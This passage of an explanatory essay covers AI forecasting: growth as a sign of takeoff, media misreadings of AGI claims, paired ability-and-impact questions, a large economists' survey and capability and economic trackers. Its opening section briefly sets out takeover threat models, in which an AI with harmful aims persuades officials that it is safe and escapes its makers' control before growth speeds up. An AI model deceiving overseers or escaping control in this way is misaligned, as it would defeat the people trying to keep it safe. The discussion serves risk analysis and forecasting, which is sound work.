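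Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the second lag might be shorter. New products spread slowly because they need testing and factories and because established companies resist competition, but conquest can be quick. The Spanish conquered Mexico in about two years. Cost also matters less when the goal is power. A system that costs $1 million a day to run would have to replace more than 3,000 office workers at $300 a day to pay for itself, but the leader of a political faction might gladly pay that for one brilliant strategist. An AI system with harmful aims might not need to win a war if it could persuade officials that it was safe and that the people warning about it were paranoid.

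Human misuse could have the same result. A government might keep its best AI secret during a cold war, or people might use AI for propaganda until it became much harder to agree on any safety measures. In either case, world output could keep growing at its usual 3 percent a year.

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and controlled much of the world's ocean trade. World economic growth didn't rise sharply until around 1850. An Aztec or Inca forecaster who waited for world output to accelerate would have been more than three centuries too late.

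The precedent is weaker if one looks at the leading countries instead of the whole world. The Maddison Project estimates that Britain's population grew by about 0.1 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and about 0.4 percent a year from 1500 to 1700. Someone tracking Britain might have noticed something unusual before 1700, though not before the conquest of Mexico. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying on the analogy, and it isn't obvious what in colonial history would correspond to an AI system escaping its makers' control.

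Critics have also objected that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe, so economic growth should speed up somewhat first. Kokotajlo replied that this might require automating something like 30 percent of human tasks, and that AI could plausibly have at least one dangerous ability by then. Another objection is that GDP, though imperfect, is something anyone can look up. He prefers a definition that captures the right thing, even if it is vaguer. He accepted that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better signal than GDP, because investors react to expected profits.

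His argument shows that the two dates could be years apart, and that either could come first. He acknowledges that it doesn't show loss of control is more likely to come first. But even a modest chance that it will is a good reason for someone planning safety measures not to wait for the growth figures.

### Growth as a measure of takeoff

Kokotajlo was partly responding to Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects to transforming the world, and people want to know whether it will be slow enough for them to react. Christiano proposed judging this by world output. By his definition, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That means growth averaging about 19 percent a year for four years before any year of 100 percent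 growth.

The great advantage of Christiano's measure is that anyone could eventually check it against published figures. Kokotajlo thinks it can be wrong about how much warning people get, and describes two cases. In the first, AI improves gradually and makes huge profits for its developers, and smaller accidents alert everyone to the danger. But firms take years to put it to use, so world growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without pausing in between. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's measure, although people had years of warning.

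In the second case, a government takes over the country's major computing centres and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system soon outmanoeuvres its opponents, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output later doubles over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year. This counts as a slow takeoff under the measure, even though people have little time to react.

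Kokotajlo would judge takeoff by whether people see small failures before large ones, how varied the leading AI systems are, how many groups have them, and how widely people understand the risk. He admits that this approach has no precise criteria. Regulation is another problem with measuring takeoff by growth. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* suggests that governments might keep AI out of housing and medicine but allow it in other fields, including AI safety research. Very powerful AI could then be in use for years with little effect on growth.

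In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia (2026). A four-year doubling of world output, his own sign of a slow takeoff, would end in December 2030 if it started now, about a year after that period. To end by November 2029, it would have had to start in November 2025, and after a year of roughly 3 percent growth, the world economy would have to grow by about 25 percent a year for the next three years. If the takeover he fears happened within three years, it would therefore very probably come before such a doubling was complete. His warning doesn't state or imply a date for AGI or faster growth.

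### How dates go wrong in the news

Headlines about AGI usually leave out the definition, so readers supply their own. The headline of International Business Times UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026) ends "as Sam Altman Predicts AGI by 2026". A reader worried about work might take this to mean mass unemployment within four months, while Agüera y Arcas could say that AGI arrived years ago.

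After the Astra launch, news coverage turned Brockman's personal opinion about an era into a corporate claim about most of the economy. His remarks were partly a guess about how people would one day look back on the period, and Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, notes that OpenAI did not officially declare that it had built AGI. But the headline of International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) attributes the "AGI Era" to the company. Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026), a news digest, reported that OpenAI had said Astra crossed the AGI threshold, and added the definition from OpenAI's charter, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

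Five days after the launch, Revell (2026) put Huang's claim in the headline *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The quotation marks show that the opinion is Huang's, but not what he meant by AGI. A careful report would add that he gave no test for AGI, that his company sells AI chips and that researchers disagree about whether Astra qualifies. It would also mention that growth and productivity had not changed much, and explain that this neither confirms nor refutes a claim about ability.

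Forecasts are just as easy to misread. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 predicts "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), compares this with the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050. Benaich's report grades its own predictions every year, but Lee points out that it gave no definition for this one. The 23-year gap may reflect a real disagreement about AI, or Benaich may have had a much easier milestone in mind. Unless he says what he meant, nobody can tell which explanation is right or grade the forecast properly.

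Numbers in the 2023 survey's abstract could be used to write two opposite headlines. "AI will outperform humans at everything by 2047" would be misleading because the survey gave only even odds of that. "Experts don't expect AI to take every job until 2116" would also mislead, since that forecast is about what machines could do, not what employers will do.

A careful version would report that AI researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, that both questions were about feasibility, and that nobody knows why the answers differ so much. For the institute's survey, it would report that the median expert saw an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it around 2050. It would also explain that the survey's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so that readers don't take 2050 as the year when robots replace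 builders.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a good reason to expect specific abilities earlier, but a weaker reason to move dates for economic impact by the same amount. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on its survey as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when the economy will change.

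## Asking about ability and impact in pairs

Anyone who forecasts growth under AI has to guess both what AI will be able to do and how the economy would respond, and the forecast alone doesn't reveal either guess. Suppose Ana and Ben each give a 16 percent chance that growth will pass some threshold, and both assume this can happen only if AI first passes a certain test of ability. Ana thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of passing the test, and that growth would then have a 20 percent chance of passing the threshold. Ben puts the first chance at 20 percent and the second at 80. If AI passes the test, Ana should raise her forecast to 20 percent and Ben should raise his to 80.

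Paired questions would have exposed this difference from the start. Each forecaster answers three questions:

1. Will AI pass a stated test of ability by a stated date?
2. Will a stated economic measure cross a threshold by a stated date?
3. If AI passes the test, will the economic measure cross the threshold?

### Four outcomes

Suppose a forecaster's answers are 40 percent, 11 percent and 20 percent. The chance that both things happen is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 percent, and subtraction gives the rest of the table.

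| | Growth crosses the threshold | Growth does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test | 8% | 32% | 40% |
| AI does not | 3% | 57% | 60% |
| Total | 11% | 89% | 100% |

The forecaster has also implied a 5 percent chance (3 / 60) that growth will cross the threshold if AI fails the test. The table can help find mistakes too. If the forecaster had given growth only a 6 percent overall chance of crossing the threshold, the answers would contradict each other, because growth can't be less likely to cross the threshold than to cross it while AI also passes the test.

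The gap between 20 percent and 5 percent may not be the effect of AI, because cheap electricity, for example, could help AI companies train better models and also help every other industry grow. Nobody can score the conditional forecast if AI fails the test.

### The largest study of this kind

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues applied the method to the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

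Instead of a single test of ability, they described three scenarios for the end of 2030:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software work | AI can do half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories with human assistants improve solar cells quickly | AI researchers do years of work in months or days |
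| Household robots | Some can unload a dishwasher in some homes | They load and unload one as fast as most people | They clean up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |

In the scenarios, an ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people, so a single impressive demonstration would not qualify. Karger and colleagues told participants to judge what AI could do, even if regulation or other obstacles delayed its use. Participants then estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to choose each scenario as the best match for 2030.

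On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. They also forecast average yearly growth in US real GDP, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
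| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

The economists' answers were consistent with each other. Their median forecasts for 2025 to 2029 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by each scenario's average probability gives 2.5 percent, the same as their overall forecast.

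Even if machines outdid people at most cognitive and physical work, the median economist expected annual growth to be only about one percentage point higher. That extra point would make the economy about 25 percent larger by 2050, but growth would still be far below Cotra's 20 to 30 percent a year. In this rapid scenario, economists' median forecast for TFP growth was 2.5 percent a year by the late 2040s, which is about two and a half times the recent rate but still below the threshold that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal proposed.

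Economists most often explained their forecasts by pointing to the slow spread of earlier technologies. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Participants with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

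The median forecasts are quite uncertain. For the late 2040s in the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth was 1 to 7 percent.

Karger and colleagues also used the scenarios to estimate how many jobs AI might eliminate. Economists expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 59.2 percent in the slow one. For today's adult population, the difference is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million. They caution that this is only a rough estimate of AI's effect, because the two worlds would probably differ in ways besides AI.

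### What forecasters disagree about

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth and concluded, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, most forecasters would expect similar economic effects from the same AI, but they disagree about how good AI will get. Acemoglu's low estimate and Trammell and Korinek's models of explosive growth seem to fit this view, because they assume AI with very different abilities.

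Karger and colleagues tested the idea by splitting up the variance of economists' growth forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. They merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one for this purpose. For growth from 2025 to 2029, the result was:

| Source of the spread | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
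| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The last figure is about one-fiftieth of 16.1 percent, but it should be larger than 16.1 percent if Cunningham were right about these economists. AI experts showed the same pattern, with 31.1 percent compared with 0.4 percent for growth in the late 2040s.

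A second survey supports this result. In February 2026, another expert panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study. If that scenario happened, the median economist expected growth of 3.0 percent, slightly less than the main study's 3.3 percent. The overall growth forecast was 2.5 percent in both surveys.

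However, 0.3 percent does not mean that economists agreed about AI. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. Their disagreement hardly affects the growth forecasts because of how the last share works. It is proportional to

(growth if rapid − growth otherwise)² × variance of the economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario.

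The published variances imply that economists expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point of growth. Two economists who differed by ten points on the chance of rapid progress would then differ by about 0.1 points on growth. If everyone expected rapid progress to add ten points of growth, the same disagreement about AI would contribute 100 times as much variance and would probably outweigh the disagreement about the economics.

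This happens in Karger and colleagues' example of two hypothetical forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent or 2.4 percent. Disagreement about which scenario will happen then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 3 percent. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate that includes people who expect AI to transform the economy, even though he seems to be wrong about most of the economists in this survey.

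### Reasons for caution

The survey displayed past growth prominently beside the questions, and Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have kept their forecasts too close to it. Participants also saw an earlier panel's average answers about the scenarios before giving their own. A future survey could test for anchoring on past growth by showing it to only half the participants.

The sample is small and largely self-selected. The researchers invited 4,866 experts. Of these, 147 (3 percent) finished the survey, and 121 met the criteria for the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it can't correct for an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend eight hours on the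 subject.

Each scenario also combines several abilities. Participants who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, which could greatly affect growth if physical tasks are the weak links. Two people who pictured different robots would appear to disagree about economics when they disagreed about AI. Karger and colleagues doubt that such differences explain much of the 16.1 percent, since participants' written explanations suggest that they read the scenarios in similar ways.

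Merging the slow and moderate scenarios has a similar effect, because disagreement about which of the two is more likely also counts as disagreement about economics. But economists' growth forecasts for the two scenarios differed by only 0.6 points, so this probably accounts for no more than one or two of the 16.1 points.

The dates may be a bigger problem for the earlier growth forecast. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, while the growth question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. If AI reached the rapid level in November 2030, none of the growth that followed would count. The forecasts for the late 2040s avoid this problem, so they are better evidence that economists expect a modest effect, but the scenarios don't specify how much AI improves after 2030.

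The survey also ended before most of this year's advances in mathematics and programming, so its 14 percent forecast for the rapid-progress scenario is now old. However, those advances did not involve the robots that the scenario requires.

### An index of ability

Forecasters can track ability before 2030 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Combining them helps because, according to Epoch AI, models usually get close to the top score on any single benchmark within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places models and benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It also proposes using the scale to detect a sudden acceleration, which might occur if AI began to automate AI research.

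Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, have the same difficulty of 145.4, but α is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, and gives each model a 90 percent range. A model needs at least four scores that are neither very high nor very low.

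The numbers have no meaning on their own. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and its *FAQ* warns that it may revisit those reference points. Forecasters could ask whether any model will be at least three times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instead of whether any will reach 210, the equivalent value on the present scale. The question would then keep its meaning if Epoch AI changed the reference points. It would still need to name the date of the estimate, because a model's value can also change when new results come in for other models.

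No value of the index corresponds to a share of the economy's work, and the index doesn't account for the cost of running a model. Developers can also train their models to do well on the benchmarks it includes. It is therefore better as an early sign of fast or slow progress than as the measure of ability in a pair.

### Signs of an economic transformation

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs on the economic side. By a singularity he meant a point beyond which advances in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly. He proposed six tests:

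- Capital can easily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- The stock of capital is rising relative to output, perhaps at an increasing rate.
- Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital.
- More productivity growth is escaping the official accounts.

In one of Nordhaus's simulations, information capital and labour have an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, high enough that no kind of work becomes a bottleneck. Capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation is constant. But when he compared an early version of the theory with US data, four of the six tests went against it, according to *Failed Singularity Model*. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

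The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this exercise monthly with a Transformation Tracker. The tracker keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. The researchers dropped two other tests for lack of timely data, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move either way. A boom in building machines would raise the ratio at first, but the ratio would fall later if each machine produced more and more.

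With the indicators they added, the tracker has twelve. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research capital; electricity generation |
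| Neutral | Growth of output, TFP and labour productivity; energy consumption; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The two supply-chain measures test whether machines are getting closer to reproducing themselves without human labour, and neither has risen much. Suppose a factory sells a machine for $100, of which $40 goes to its workers, $20 to the owners of its equipment and $40 to a supplier of parts. If the supplier splits its $40 equally between workers and owners of equipment, capital receives $40 of the $100, or 40 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that nobody in the chain was paying for labour.

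To rate an indicator, the Stanford researchers fit a straight-line trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for the tendency of unusually high or low values to persist. They then simulate thousands of paths the indicator might have taken if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and compare its average for the latest year with the simulations. An average above 95 percent of the simulations is strong evidence, and one above 80 to 95 percent of them is mild evidence. An average in the bottom 20 percent counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

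If nothing had changed since 2010, about 0.6 of the twelve indicators would be rated strong and 1.8 mild by chance. The actual counts are higher, at two strong and four mild, but the indicators overlap, so they are not six separate pieces of evidence. Because the comparison is with the 2010 level, a slow rise that began long before modern AI can also be rated strong, and both strong indicators are of this kind. The researchers chose this rule because they count the continuation of such trends as evidence, but it makes the ratings a poor guide to whether AI has changed anything recently. They report no decisive evidence of transformation.

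Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are an unusual indicator because they could rise before growth does. Someone who expects to be five times richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and will lend only at a high rate. Very productive machines would also push rates up, because firms would compete to borrow to buy them. The tracker uses the yield on ten-year US government bonds that protect investors against inflation. That yield is high, though within its historical range. Government borrowing can raise it too, and investors may be wrong about AI.

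### A pair of questions for 2030

A useful pair should leave some time between the test of ability and the end of the growth period. One possibility is:

1. By 31 December 2028, will AI systems on public sale be able to do at least 80 percent of a sample of US office tasks as cheaply and reliably as professionals?
2. Will US real GDP grow by an average of at least 5 percent a year from the fourth quarter of 2028 to the fourth quarter of 2030?
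3. If the answer to the first question is yes, what is the chance that the answer to the second will be yes?

For the first question, a named research organisation could run a trial like the one suggested for Davidson's share of tasks, using a private list drawn up now and weighted by 2025 wages. In early 2029 it would give 200 of the tasks to professionals and to AI systems on sale by the deadline. Judges would compare the results without knowing which came from AI. The cost of AI would include failed attempts and checking, and each task would have several versions to test reliability. AI would pass if it matched the professionals on at least 160 tasks. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, so a narrow pass or failure would be weak evidence. The question should also name a second organisation in case the first no longer exists.

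The growth threshold is high enough to exclude most ordinary booms. US growth averaged about 4 percent from 1951 to 1973. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist put the chance of growth exceeding 5.5 percent a year in the late 2020s at 10 percent, even with rapid AI progress. If GDP at the end of 2028 is below its earlier peak, growth should be measured from that peak, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's rule for recoveries.

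The source would be the Bureau of Economic Analysis' third estimate for the fourth quarter of 2030, normally due in late March 2031. Both GDP figures have to come from that release, because the bureau also revises earlier years. If the release puts real GDP at $25.50 trillion at the end of 2028 and $28.15 trillion two years later, growth is 5.07 percent a year and the question resolves as "yes". If the bureau later lowers the second figure to $28.05 trillion, growth falls to 4.88 percent, but the answer does not change. Forecasters can depend less on such small differences by also giving a median and an 80 percent range for growth itself, as Karger and colleagues asked participants to do.

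If AI passed the ability test and growth crossed the threshold, forecasters like Ben would look much better than forecasters like Ana. That result would also be evidence that adoption can be fast, although somebody would still have to check whether a tax cut or an investment boom had caused the growth.

If AI passed and growth stayed near 2.5 percent, Ana's position would look stronger, but it would be unclear why growth hadn't risen. Asking how much people use AI would help explain it. Karger and colleagues asked what share of US working hours generative AI would assist in 2030, as measured by a regular survey. Economists' median answer was 10.1 percent overall and 24.2 percent if AI progressed rapidly. If the share were 10 percent, slow adoption would be the most likely explanation for ordinary growth, but if it were 60 percent, weak links or poor measurement would be more likely. Asking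 the growth question again for 2033 to 2035 would show whether the effect was just late.

If the economy grew fast but no AI had passed the test, that would suggest that something other than general office ability caused the growth. The cause might be a building boom, or robots and other narrow systems that the test doesn't cover. If such systems were the cause, the ability question would have been about the wrong abilities.

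If neither happened, forecasters would learn that AI had progressed more slowly than some of them expected, but almost nothing about how the economy responds to capable AI. Ana's 20 percent and Ben's 80 percent would both remain untested. Also asking the questions with pass marks of 20 and 50 percent would make this outcome less likely, because AI could reach a lower mark even if it missed the highest one.
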